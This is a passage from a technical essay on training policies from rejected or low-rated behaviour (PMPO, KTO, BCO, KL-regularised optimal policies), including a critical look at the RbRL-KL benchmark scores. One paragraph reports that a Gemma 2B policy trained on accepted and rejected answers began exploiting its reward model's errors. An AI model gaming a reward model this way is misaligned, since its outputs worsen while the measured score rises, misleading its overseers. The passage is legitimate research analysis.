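
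$$\frac{1}{1-F}\sum_\sigma \pi_{ref}(\sigma)\,\big(1-f(\sigma)\big)\ln\pi_\theta(\sigma)$$

Multiplying out the bracket gives two sums. One is plain imitation of everything the reference policy does, which equals minus the KL divergence from the reference to the new policy, plus a constant. The other has a minus sign and lowers the probability of each clip in proportion to its chance of failure. Rescaling so that the weights on the failures sum to one gives

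$$J(\theta)=-\sum_\sigma\frac{\pi_{ref}(\sigma)f(\sigma)}{F}\ln\pi_\theta(\sigma)-\frac1F\,D_{KL}(\pi_{ref}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

This objective has the same maximum as before, but maximising it now means lowering the likelihood of rejected samples while staying close to the reference. The reference comes first in the divergence, so the penalty is large when the policy stops doing something the reference did, which protects good behaviour that nobody labelled.

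Suppose the reference policy produces four clips equally often and a rater rejects two. F is 0.5, so the divergence has a weight of 2. Each rejected clip gets a push of 0.5, and each of the four clips gets a pull of 2 × 0.25, which is also 0.5. The push and pull cancel on the rejected clips, so the new policy splits its probability between the two accepted ones. If the divergence had a weight of 3, the pull would be stronger than the push on every clip, and each rejected clip would keep a probability of 12.5%.

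Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace 1/F, which varies from state to state, with a single constant β. They then add back the imitation of accepted samples, with α setting the balance:

$$J(\theta)=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{acc}[\ln\pi_\theta]-(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{rej}[\ln\pi_\theta]-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi_{ref}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$$

Setting α to 1 and β to 0 gives filtered imitation. With α at 0, the policy learns only from rejections. Accepted and rejected samples don't have to come in pairs, and there can be any number of each.

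### How strong the pull has to be

F is the share of behaviour the rater rejects, so the derived weight 1/F is never below 1. The weight falls from 10 when F is 0.1 to about 1.1 when F is 0.9, because a policy that is mostly wrong has to be freer to move away from its reference.

A one-dimensional example shows the effect of other weights. Suppose the reference policy's behaviour averages 0, with the rejected half averaging -1 and the accepted half +1. If the new policy is a Gaussian with a fixed spread and learns only from the rejected half, its best mean is 1/(β - 1).

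| β | Where the policy's mean settles |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 |
| 2 (the derived value) | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 10 |
| 1 or less | Nowhere, because the push always wins |

At the derived value, the policy's mean equals the average of the accepted half, although training used none of those labels. At smaller values, the policy overshoots that average.

The example also shows a weakness when almost everything fails. If 99% of the reference's behaviour is bad, 1/F is about 1.01, and push and pull nearly cancel. An error of only 0.01 in the estimated average of the failures then shifts the policy's target by about 1. Raising β to 2 reduces the shift to 0.01, but the policy then moves only from -0.98 to -0.96 before it needs a new reference. Cao's argument that failures are plentiful and easy to collect is therefore weakest when nearly all behaviour fails. Learning from rejections alone suits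 a policy that already succeeds fairly often.

The method also needs a good estimate of the divergence, and Abdolmaleki and colleagues give this requirement as its main limitation. A program can calculate the divergence exactly for a Gaussian policy in a given state, or for a language model choosing its next token. In other cases, a good estimate requires many samples from the reference policy.

### How PMPO performed

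Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested PMPO on simulated bodies, including humanoids that had to stand, walk and run. In each state, they sampled four actions from the reference policy, scored them with a separately learned value function, and labelled the best two as accepted and the other two as rejected. PMPO matched or beat MPO when it learned from both the accepted and the rejected actions.

The policy could learn these tasks from rejected actions alone if β was above about 1. This fits the one-dimensional example, in which a policy trained on rejections has no stopping point until β exceeds 1. With no KL term, training on rejections could quickly collapse. β hardly mattered when the policy learned only from accepted actions. Learning from both accepted and rejected actions worked best on all tasks when β was above 0.5.

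However, these rejections were more informative than a collection of falls. They were the worse two of the four actions the policy currently proposed, so they also identified the better two. An action could be perfectly sound and still be rejected because two others were better.

The robot stacking test was closer to learning from stored clips. It used 140,000 episodes from an earlier training run. A value function trained on all of them labelled the steps in the first 40,000 as accepted or rejected.

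| What entered the policy loss | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitation of everything | 24 |
| Imitation of everything, plus accepted steps | 26 |
| Accepted steps only | 27 |
| Imitation of everything, plus repulsion from rejected steps | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

Imitating every episode is the same as staying close to the policy that produced the data, so the fourth row is PMPO with rejections alone. The fairest comparison is between the policies with results of 26 and 77, because both were trained on every episode and differed only in which labels they used.

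Abdolmaleki and colleagues say they built the dataset to make the effect strong, and that it might be weaker in more natural settings. The labelled episodes contained few good steps, which limited the policies that relied on accepted steps. The value function could have labelled the other 100,000 episodes too, and a policy that copied the accepted steps from all 140,000 would have been harder to beat. The test shows that repulsion can offset the harm from bad data when good labels are scarce, but not that it works better than thorough filtering.

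The last test used Gemma 2B, a small language model. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and a reward model trained on human comparisons chose two to accept and two to reject. The policy learned fastest when trained on both accepted and rejected answers, but it also began exploiting the reward model's mistakes soonest. Partway through training, its answers got worse according to GPT-4, an independent judge. Pushing the policy away from rejected answers evidently made it better at fitting the labels, including the wrong ones.

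In the control and language tests, learned models supplied the labels. Labels from people would not contain a reward model's errors, but these experiments can't show how human errors would affect PMPO.

### Learning from thumbs up and thumbs down

A user who clicks thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer labels that one answer without comparing it to another. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed a loss for such labels in *KTO*. They named it Kahneman–Tversky optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

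For an answer y to a prompt x, KTO measures how far training has changed the answer's probability:

$$r=\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)},\qquad z_0=D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{ref})$$

The reference point z<sub>0</sub> is the average of r over the answers that the current policy would give. It isn't a cut-off on the ratings, since the labels already separate good answers from bad. With g for the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, the loss for one answer is

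$$L=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\big(1-g(\beta(r-z_0))\big)&\text{thumbs up}\\[2pt]\lambda_U\big(1-g(\beta(z_0-r))\big)&\text{thumbs down}\end{cases}$$

Training raises r for good answers and lowers it for bad ones. β sets how quickly the loss levels off and is usually 0.1. The loss for a bad answer can't fall below zero, unlike the loss for plain repulsion.

The strength of the push is proportional to g(1 - g), so it peaks when r equals z<sub>0</sub> and fades on both sides. KTO stops pushing once the policy has made a bad answer very improbable. It also nearly ignores a bad answer that the policy has made far more probable than its reference point. Ethayarajh and colleagues think this second effect may help, because an example that contradicts the policy so strongly may be mislabelled. They concede that KTO may also ignore examples that are difficult but necessary.

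KTO limits repulsion differently from PMPO. The program treats z<sub>0</sub> as a fixed number when it computes the gradient, so no term in the loss pulls the policy back to the reference, and the push away from low-rated answers just fades. Sampling enough answers to compute z<sub>0</sub> properly would be slow, so the program estimates it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch, averaging r over those pairs, and replacing a negative average with zero.

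The weights λ<sub>D</sub> and λ<sub>U</sub> correct for unequal numbers of good and bad answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues found it best to give the good answers between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. With ten bad answers for every good one, each good answer should count 10 to 15 times as much as each bad answer. They suggest giving the bad answers more weight where avoiding harm matters most, such as when preventing toxic output.

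### How well KTO works

The main alternative to KTO was direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On one 7-billion-parameter model, KTO still beat DPO after they discarded up to 90% of the good answers.

They also changed parts of the loss to see which ones mattered. The scores below are percentages on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks).

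| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on feedback | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO with no reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO with half the weight on good answers | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO with a push that fades only on examples already learned | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO with a push that never fades | 42.0 | 6.1 |

The last row comes closest to unlimited attraction and repulsion, and performance on the reasoning tasks collapsed. The change removed the fading for both good and bad answers, so it doesn't show the effect of repulsion alone. Halving the weight on good answers also hurt performance badly, which suggests that bad examples shouldn't dominate.

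Most of these labels came from comparisons between two answers. The preferred answer was labelled good and the other bad, which Ethayarajh and colleagues call a naive assumption, so some of the "bad" answers were probably fine. KTO's success with such labels is encouraging for noisy human feedback, but it is little evidence of how well KTO would work with ratings that record how good each answer is.

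Later work is more mixed. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) describes KTO as effective in practice, but its own loss did better than KTO on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) contrasts KTO with binary classifier optimization (BCO), which treats r as the score of a classifier that distinguishes thumbs-up answers from thumbs-down ones. The table shows each method's push on a thumbs-down answer as a share of its maximum, assuming that all methods use the same reference point and a β of 0.1.

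| r - z<sub>0</sub> | Plain repulsion | KTO | BCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| -50 (already much less likely) | 100% | 3% | 1% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| +50 (much more likely) | 100% | 3% | 99% |

BCO keeps lowering the probability of a bad answer while that answer remains likely, and stops once it is unlikely. That seems the more sensible approach if the labels are reliable. Yet a KTO variant whose updates shrink only on examples already learned behaves in almost the same way, and it scored 11 points lower than standard KTO on GSM8K and about 9 points lower on BIG-Bench Hard. The better choice probably depends on how many labels are wrong.

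### Adding failures that nobody recorded

Stored failures cover only the mistakes that an agent happened to make. *Preference-Based Policy Optimization from Sparse-Reward Offline Dataset* (Qiu, Cui and colleagues, ICLR 2026) describes a method that adds synthetic ones. The method learns from stored data on tasks that reward only success. It does not use value estimates, because in such tasks they can be far too optimistic about actions that the data barely cover. Instead, it trains the policy to favour successful behaviour over recorded failures and over synthetic behaviour outside the data. Qiu and colleagues report that it substantially outperformed existing methods in learning speed and final performance.

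Papernotes' *Preference-based Policy Optimization from Sparse-reward Offline Dataset*, an online summary of the paper, describes two ways to make a counterexample from a successful run. One adds random noise to each action. The other replaces each action with what a failed run did in the most similar state. The loss, slightly simplified, is

$$L=-\ln g\big(A^{+}-w\,A^{-}\big)$$

A<sup>+</sup> and A<sup>-</sup> are scaled, discounted sums of the policy's log-probabilities over the successful and failed segments, and w is between 0 and 1. If w is 1, lowering both sums equally leaves the loss unchanged, so good behaviour could become improbable along with bad. If w is 0.5, lowering both by 10 reduces A<sup>+</sup> − wA<sup>-</sup> by 5 and raises the loss. Down-weighting failures therefore favours policies that keep the successes probable.

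Synthetic failures could also help correct mistakes on both sides of the right answer. Adding noise to a robot hand's correct grip of 6 newtons gives counterexamples at 5 and 7 newtons, which push the policy towards 6 newtons from both sides. This assumes that the altered actions are worse. If 5 newtons also holds the object safely, the loss penalises a good grip. In Walker, a small change to one of the six forces will often do no harm.

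According to Papernotes, the method scored 16.3 on one door-opening dataset, against 3.6 for a method that contrasts successes only with recorded failures. On an expert dataset for moving objects, the two methods scored 111.2 and 110.2. The synthetic failures seem to help most where the original data are poor.

In *PREFINE*, Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026) apply a related method to a policy that already works. They build contrasting trajectories from the policy's own samples and use them to fine-tune it to be safer. They report that this reduced constraint violations and catastrophic failures by over 60% and maintained the original reward behaviour.

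### From two labels to several rating classes

All of these methods sort behaviour into good and bad. To use a four-class scale with them, a designer has to decide where to divide it and how much the classes on each side should differ.

To use scores with KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest counting those above a threshold as good and the rest as bad, and giving extreme scores more weight. "Very bad" might then get three times the weight of "bad". However, the push fades exponentially, so tripling the weight has a limited effect on how far the policy moves. With β at 0.1, the stronger push takes only 11 more units of r to fade to any given low level. Separating the classes more clearly would need a different reference point for each. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave losses designed for scores to future work.

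PMPO needs less change, because f(σ) can be any number from 0 to 1. The first three RbRL-KL weights (1, 0.5 and 0.25) can serve as failure probabilities, with 0 for the top class. If the reference policy produces clips from all four classes equally often, F is 0.4375 and the derived β is about 2.29.

| Rating | Chance of failure | Push | Pull | Pull minus push | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
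| "Very bad" | 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0 | 0% |
| "Bad" | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 22.2% |
| "Good" | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 33.3% |
| "Very good" | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 44.4% |

The policy ends up furthest from the worst clip and closest to the best, as Wu and colleagues intended, without an unlimited push. The probability of the "good" clip rises from 25% to 33.3%, even though the loss contains a push away from it.

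The zero point also moves automatically, because it is the policy's current average chance of failure, F. Clips with a lower chance of failure than F gain probability, and clips with a higher chance lose it. Once the policy produces 80% "very good" clips and 20% "good" ones, F drops to 0.05, and the same update cuts the share of "good" clips from 20% to 15.8%. Unlike RbRL-KL, this version would drive the policy away from "good" clips only once the policy could usually do better.

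Published refinements of KTO seem instead to have made the labels finer by applying them to smaller pieces of behaviour. *Step-KTO* (2025) adds a right-or-wrong label for each step of a mathematical solution, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) adds feedback on individual functions in a program. This helps when a failed run contains sound steps, but each piece is still labelled either good or bad. A graded version of PMPO trained on human ratings would be a natural method to compare with RbRL-KL, but nobody appears to have tested one.

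## Is a good policy really further from low-rated behaviour?

With graded failure probabilities, PMPO left the policy furthest from the "very bad" clip and closest to the "very good" one, as Wu and colleagues think a good policy should be. But the reference policy in that example produced all four classes equally often, whereas an agent in training produces far more bad behaviour than good. Compared with its reference, a good policy still cuts the probability of the worst behaviour by the largest factor and raises that of the best by the largest factor. But it may remain closer to the worst class than to the best, because it started so close to the worst.

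### The best trade-off between reward and closeness

Testing the rule requires a definition of a good policy. A common one is the policy that earns the most reward after paying a price for moving away from a reference policy:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_\sigma \pi(\sigma)\,r(\sigma)-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})$$

Here r(σ) is the reward of clip σ, and β sets the price. A large β keeps the policy close to its reference. The best policy has a simple formula:

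$$\pi^*(\sigma)=\frac{\pi_{ref}(\sigma)\,e^{r(\sigma)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_\sigma \pi_{ref}(\sigma)\,e^{r(\sigma)/\beta}$$

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces this result to control theory, where Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) reached it independently. Language-model researchers later rediscovered it. The same distribution is the target of weighted imitation, with β in place of the temperature η.

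*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves it in a few lines. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* gives r(σ) = β ln(π*(σ)/π<sub>ref</sub>(σ)) + β ln Z. Substituting this for the reward in the objective makes the reference policy cancel:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on the policy, and it vanishes only when the policy equals π*, so π* is the one best policy.

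### Why the change in probability follows the reward

The same formula shows how much the best policy changes the probability of each clip:

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(\sigma)}{\pi_{ref}(\sigma)}=\frac{r(\sigma)-\beta\ln Z}{\beta}$$

Since Z is the same for every clip, the ratio of new to old probability is always higher for a clip with more reward. With β at 1, each extra point of reward multiplies that ratio by 2.72, however common the clip was before. If "further from" means "reduced by a larger factor", the rule is therefore provably true for this kind of policy.

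The result also holds when the reference, rather than the policy, comes first in the KL divergence. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives that the ratio of new to old probability is then β/(λ - r), where the constant λ is larger than any reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. This ratio also rises with reward.

However, the theorem is about the reward used in training, which may disagree with the ratings. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that if a learned reward scores a worse sample above a better one, the best policy for that reward will favour the worse sample.

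### Luck and unfinished clips

The formula also assumes that the policy can choose the probability of each clip freely, but a policy only chooses actions. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, give the version for a single action a in state s:

$$\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{ref}(a\mid s)}=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$$

Q* is the highest total reward the agent can expect after taking the action, and V* is the highest it can expect from the state, both after subtracting the penalty for moving away from the reference. When actions have fixed consequences, adding up these changes over a complete run gives the formula for whole clips. When the consequences are partly random, the sum and the formula can differ.

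Suppose an agent starts out choosing equally often between a safe route, which always earns 1, and a risky one, which earns 3 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The risky route earns 1.8 on average, so at β = 1 the best policy takes it 69% of the time. The share of runs that earn nothing rises from 20% to 28%, while the share of safe runs falls from 50% to 31%. The best policy produces the lowest-rated outcome more often and a better one less often, because the risky route earns more on average.

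Physics simulators such as Walker's normally leave little to chance after the starting position. But people rate short segments, and for a segment the sum of the changes is

$$\beta\sum_t\ln\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{ref}(a_t\mid s_t)}=\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{end})-V^*(s_{start})$$

Suppose two segments start from the same state, worth 500. In the first, Walker earns 45 but ends toppling forwards, with only 100 still to come. In the second, it earns 40 and ends upright, with 465 to come. Adding what was earned to what is still to come, then subtracting the starting 500, gives -355 for the first and +5 for the second. The second segment therefore becomes more likely and the first much less likely, even though the first earned more. Ratings predict these changes only if the rater considers the position Walker ends in as well as how the clip looked.

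### Why distance can run the other way

Distance is a different matter from change. Suppose a class consists of everything the reference policy does that has one particular reward, in the reference's own proportions. The best policy multiplies the probability of each of these clips by the same factor, so it leaves their proportions alone. The KL divergence from the class to the best policy then reduces to

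$$D_{KL}(\text{class }i\,\|\,\pi^*)=-\ln\pi^*(\text{class }i)=-\ln\frac{p_i\,e^{r_i/\beta}}{Z}$$

where p<sub>i</sub> is the share of the reference's behaviour that falls in the class. The distance depends on the reward and also on how common the class was.

The following figures are an original illustration, not experimental results. The reference policy produces "very bad" behaviour half the time and "very good" behaviour one time in twenty. Each cell gives the distance from the class to the best policy, followed by how often the best policy produces that class.

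| Class | Share in reference | Reward | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Very bad" | 50% | 0 | 4.13 (1.6%) | 1.93 (14.6%) | 1.18 (30.7%) |
| "Bad" | 30% | 1 | 2.64 (7.1%) | 1.44 (23.8%) | 1.19 (30.4%) |
| "Good" | 15% | 2 | 1.33 (26.4%) | 1.13 (32.3%) | 1.38 (25.1%) |
| "Very good" | 5% | 3 | 0.43 (64.9%) | 1.23 (29.3%) | 1.98 (13.8%) |

At β = 0.5 the rule holds. At β = 1 the top two classes are swapped, so the best policy is closer to "good" behaviour than to "very good". At β = 2 the whole order is reversed, and the best policy is closest to the "very bad" clips.

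A lemma in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2026) explains the reversal. A policy's shortfall from the best achievable value of J equals β times the KL divergence from that policy to the best one. We can treat each rating class as a policy that produces only the clips in that class. The distance therefore ranks the classes by reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference, not by reward alone. At β = 2, a policy that produced only "very good" clips would have a reward of 3 but a penalty of 2 ln(1/0.05), or about 6, for excluding everything else the reference produces. A policy that produced only "very bad" clips would have zero reward but a penalty of only about 1.4, so it would have a higher J and be closer to the best policy.

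For any two classes, the best policy is closer to the better one only if the difference in reward, divided by β, exceeds the logarithm of how many times more common the worse class was. In this example, the rule holds for every pair of classes when β is below 0.91, and the order is completely reversed when β is above 1.96. If an untrained Walker produced 90 "very bad" clips, 6 "bad", 3 "good" and 1 "very good", the rule would hold only for β below 0.37. Wu and colleagues motivate their method partly by the abundance of low-rated segments, but that abundance can keep a cautious policy close to low-rated behaviour.

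The order of the arguments in the KL divergence matters here too. With the policy first, the distance to any class is infinite if the policy does anything outside that class. The comparison would then be useless unless smooth approximations replaced the classes, like the Gaussians in RbRL-KL.

### Can a better definition of "good" save the rule?

A defender of the rule could fairly object that the policy at β = 2 isn't good in any ordinary sense, since it behaves very badly 31% of the time and earns an average reward of only 1.22, compared with 0.75 for the reference. As β shrinks, the reward gaps eventually outweigh any difference in how common the classes were, and the policy ends up further from low-rated behaviour than from high-rated behaviour. Repeated rounds of training have the same effect as a smaller β, as they do in weighted imitation.

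But a high reward doesn't guarantee that a policy is further from lower-rated behaviour. If the penalty puts the reference first, the best policy at β = 0.1 is "very good" 95% of the time and earns an average of 2.9 out of 3. Its distances from the other three classes, starting with the worst, are 4.10, 4.20 and 4.20, so it is slightly closer to "very bad" behaviour than to "good". In this example, the three lower classes stay in reversed order at every β, even when the policy is almost perfect.

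Some tasks would produce the same pattern under any training method. A well-trained controller that balances a pole nearly always succeeds, and when it fails, the pole falls over completely. Its rare failures are therefore "very bad", and it hardly ever produces a mediocre run. Its behaviour is very close to the top class, as the rule requires, but closer to the bottom class than to the classes in between.

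The rule can also fail when Gaussians represent the classes, as in RbRL-KL. Suppose the four classes have means of -2, -1, 1 and 3 on some feature, and all variances are 1. A policy with a mean of 0.5 is better than one with a mean of 0, but its distances from the classes are 3.13, 1.13, 0.13 and 3.13, so it is as far from the best behaviour as from the worst. The order becomes correct only when the policy's mean passes 2, halfway between "good" and "very good".

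Clips in the same class may also differ in reward. The best policy then favours some of them over others, which adds to its distance from the class as a whole. A class whose rewards vary widely can therefore look further from the policy than a class with uniform rewards, even if the policy produces clips from both equally often.

A designer who wants distances to follow ratings could change the reward. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that the balance between rewards and reference probabilities largely determines which kinds of behaviour the best policy keeps. Lowering β doesn't make a rare good solution more probable relative to a common one with the same reward. The paper's method therefore raises the reward of good samples that the reference rarely produces, until the best policy makes all the good samples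 equally probable.

Giving all four classes a bonus of β ln(1/p<sub>i</sub>) would cancel the effect of how common each class was. At β = 2, the best policy would then produce them 10%, 17%, 28% and 46% of the time, from the lowest rated to the highest. However, the "very good" class would need a bonus of 6.0, twice its own reward, and the "very bad" class would get 1.4. Most of the training signal would then come from how rare each class was rather than from people's ratings of the clips.

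### Where attraction turns into repulsion

The formula for relative change also supplies a zero point, β ln Z. Clips with a reward above it gain probability, and clips below it lose probability. In the four-class example, the best policy multiplies the probability of each class by these factors:

| β | Zero point | "Very bad" | "Bad" | "Good" | "Very good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.72 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 1.76 | 12.98 |
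| 1 | 1.23 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 2.16 | 5.86 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 1.01 | 1.67 | 2.76 |

"Good" clips, with a reward of 2, gain probability in all three cases. At β = 2, even "bad" clips gain slightly. The reference policy is so poor that producing more "good" behaviour is an improvement, even though better behaviour exists.

The zero point always lies between the reference policy's average reward, here 0.75, and the highest reward, here 3. It approaches the average as β grows. As β approaches zero, it rises to the highest reward and the policy concentrates on the best behaviour that the reference ever produces, a limit that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also describes. Every class but the best then loses probability, and these are the same classes that RbRL-KL pushes away from. In this example, "good" clips start to lose probability only when β falls below about 0.36.

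Training in rounds also eventually moves the policy away from "good" clips, as it does in the graded version of PMPO. With β at 1, the zero point rises from 1.23 in the first round to 2.20 in the second, and the policy starts to move away from "good" clips only in the second round, whereas RbRL-KL pushes it away from them from the start.

Cao and colleagues show that the choice of zero point also determines whether training on stored data can settle at the best policy. They analyse updates for language models that take each clip's reward, subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference, and compare the result with a baseline. At the best policy, this result equals β ln Z for every clip, so a baseline of β ln Z leaves the policy unchanged. With any other baseline, training generally moves the policy away from the best one unless the program reweights the stored runs to account for the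 change of policy, and that correction becomes unstable over long runs. A baseline that is too high would keep pushing the policy away from all the stored clips, including the excellent ones, so experiments that vary the baseline are relevant to stability.

This result is also a problem for adding a graded push to an objective that is already correct. The best policy for that objective already balances reward against closeness, so an extra push will usually make it worse. The push could still speed up early learning or compensate for errors in the reward model, but it would have to fade as the policy improved, or it would do harm later.

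### Near misses

A low-rated run can differ from an excellent one in a single step. Suppose a robot carries a glass across a room in 50 steps. At each step it holds the glass properly with probability 0.959, holds it awkwardly with probability 0.04 and drops it with probability 0.001. This is a good policy, since it delivers the glass about 95% of the time. Measured as before, by minus the log of each clip's probability, three clips lie at these distances from the policy:

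| Clip | Rating | Distance to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the glass properly for all 50 steps | "Very good" | 2.1 |
| Holds it properly for 49 steps, then drops it | "Very bad" | 9.0 |
| Holds it awkwardly for all 50 steps, but delivers it | "Good" | 160.9 |

The policy would take almost every action in the "very bad" clip, so it is far closer to that clip than to the "good" one. Wu and colleagues intend their push to drive the agent away from poor clips and the regions around them, but the region around a near miss includes the excellent run.

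Even the relative version of the rule can fail here, because the policy, though good, is not the exact optimum for these ratings. Suppose the robot's earlier policy gave the three options probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. The robot dropped the glass in about 40% of runs under that policy, and drops it in only 5% under the new one. Yet the rated clip, in which it drops the glass after 49 careful steps, has become about seven trillion times more probable, because each careful step has become more probable. The rule can therefore hold for drops in general but fail for the one clip that a person rated.

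When two runs are identical up to some step, the part they share can't show which run is better. *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) bases a training method on this observation. A language model diagnoses where its attempt went wrong and restarts from that point, and the training loss compares only the steps that follow. This agrees with the theory, in which the shared steps change the log-probability of both runs equally if actions have fixed consequences. Any difference between the two changes must then come from the steps after the runs diverge.

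Failed solutions to mathematical problems, like failed programming attempts, often contain long correct stretches. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, looked for the first mistake in a language model's failed solutions and found that more than 60% of these mistakes came after the 50th step. On 334 problems that the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts each, continuing from the mistaken step succeeded 0.07% of the time, but replacing that one step raised the success rate to 1.56%.

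That is a 22-fold increase, but most continuations still failed, so only a few of these runs were a single step from success. The model also saw a correct solution when it wrote the replacement step, and without that solution the success rate was only 0.17%. The study is better evidence that failed runs contain sound steps than that near misses are common.

Training can also go wrong when the good and bad examples are similar. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, trained small language models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When they trained one model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose. Lowering the probability of "Never" had also lowered that of "No", because the network represents the two words similarly. The loss still improved because the gap between the two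 answers moved in the right direction. The theorem describes the best policy, but a network still being trained towards it can behave quite differently.

These problems are smaller if we compare actions in the same state instead of whole trajectories. The robot's policy would then be close to the proper grip and very far from letting go, whatever happened in the other 49 steps. In practice, it is hard to find the step that mattered. In *My FAULT*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well different methods find it, using a language model doing household tasks in a text-based game. Another model marked the decisive mistake in each failed run, and they measured how high it ranked in each method's list of penalised steps. The score is 1 if the decisive step always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Random ordering scored 0.266, and a method that compares steps taken in similar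 situations scored 0.303.

The paper's own method scored 0.494. After each run, the agent diagnoses its mistakes and has to quote the step where each one occurred. A statistical model then estimates how strongly each type of mistake is associated with failure, and the stronger the association, the more training penalises the steps where that mistake occurred. This applies the graded push to individual mistakes, so a late error doesn't count against the sound steps before it.

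## Has the graded push improved learning?

Pushing a policy away from the worst behaviour could help an agent learn, even though a good policy doesn't always lie furthest from it. The only direct test of the graded push appears to be Wu and colleagues' own comparison of RbRL-KL with RbRL, which has the same reward learning but no push.

### RbRL-KL against RbRL

The tests used six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of physics simulations. In Cartpole-balance, the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. In Ball-in-cup, it swings a ball on a string into a cup, and in Finger-spin, it flicks a hinged body to keep it turning. The other three tasks use the simulated bodies HalfCheetah, Walker and Quadruped. Wu and colleagues trained each method with three, four, five and six rating classes, using ten random seeds per setting. They scored the policies with the simulator's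 own reward.

Each cell below shows RbRL's average score, then RbRL-KL's. A dagger marks cells where RbRL-KL scored higher and the ranges within one standard error of each average don't overlap.

| Task | 3 classes | 4 classes | 5 classes | 6 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-balance | 342 / 395 | 403 / 418 | 350 / 429 | 307 / 382 † |
| Ball-in-cup | 706 / 856 | 789 / 861 | 698 / 791 | 829 / 874 |
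| Finger-spin | 531 / 519 | 512 / 579 † | 558 / 635 † | 560 / 646 † |
| HalfCheetah | 163 / 261 † | 239 / 337 † | 205 / 297 † | 235 / 304 |
| Walker | 633 / 724 † | 606 / 742 † | 723 / 754 | 798 / 825 |
| Quadruped | 454 / 420 | 308 / 477 † | 228 / 742 † | 200 / 307 |

RbRL-KL scored higher in 22 of the 24 cells, but the ranges overlap in 11 of those. Even the daggers are weak evidence, because two averages can easily differ by more than their standard errors by chance. With ten runs per method, only three of the differences pass the usual 5% test: Finger-spin with six classes, HalfCheetah with five and Quadruped with five. If the push did nothing, about one of the 24 comparisons would pass by chance.

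RbRL-KL scored lower on Finger-spin and Quadruped with three classes. Wu and colleagues explain that with so few classes, the lower-rated clips are lumped together in a broad group, so the push is nearly uniform and the policy is more likely to get stuck at a local optimum. They argue that a finer scale separates the clips better and makes the push more effective.

Both losses are much smaller than the noise, so they may not need explaining. The rest of the table doesn't fit this explanation well either. HalfCheetah and Ball-in-cup had their largest percentage gains with three classes. Without Quadruped, the average gain over the five remaining tasks is 22% with three classes and 16% with six.

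Quadruped is different because RbRL itself gets much worse there as the number of classes grows, falling from 454 to 200. Someone using RbRL would simply choose three classes. A comparison of each method at its best setting therefore gives a better idea of the practical benefit:

| Task | RbRL's best | RbRL-KL's best | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-balance | 403 | 429 | 6% |
| Ball-in-cup | 829 | 874 | 5% |
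| Finger-spin | 560 | 646 | 15% |
| HalfCheetah | 239 | 337 | 41% |
| Walker | 798 | 825 | 3% |
| Quadruped | 454 | 742 | 63% |

The two largest gains, on HalfCheetah and Quadruped, depend on scores that are open to question.

### Problems with the reported scores

RbRL-KL has the same score, 742.05 with a standard error of 50.99, on Quadruped with five classes and on Walker with four. Two separate sets of ten runs would almost never match to every reported digit, so one entry is probably a copying mistake. Both versions of the paper contain it. The largest gain that Wu and colleagues report, 226%, is calculated from the Quadruped entry.

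It isn't clear which entry is wrong. In the first version, the axis on the plot of Quadruped learning curves reaches 800, and Wu and colleagues describe the five-class curve as well above RbRL's. This suggests that the Quadruped score may be correct and the Walker score may be a copy of it. The Quadruped score would still be strange, since the same method scored 477 with four classes and 307 with six. If the Quadruped score is the mistake, the gain at the best settings falls from 63% to 5%.

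The HalfCheetah scores changed between the two versions, which Wu and colleagues posted in January and November 2025:

| HalfCheetah | 3 classes | 4 classes | 5 classes | 6 classes |
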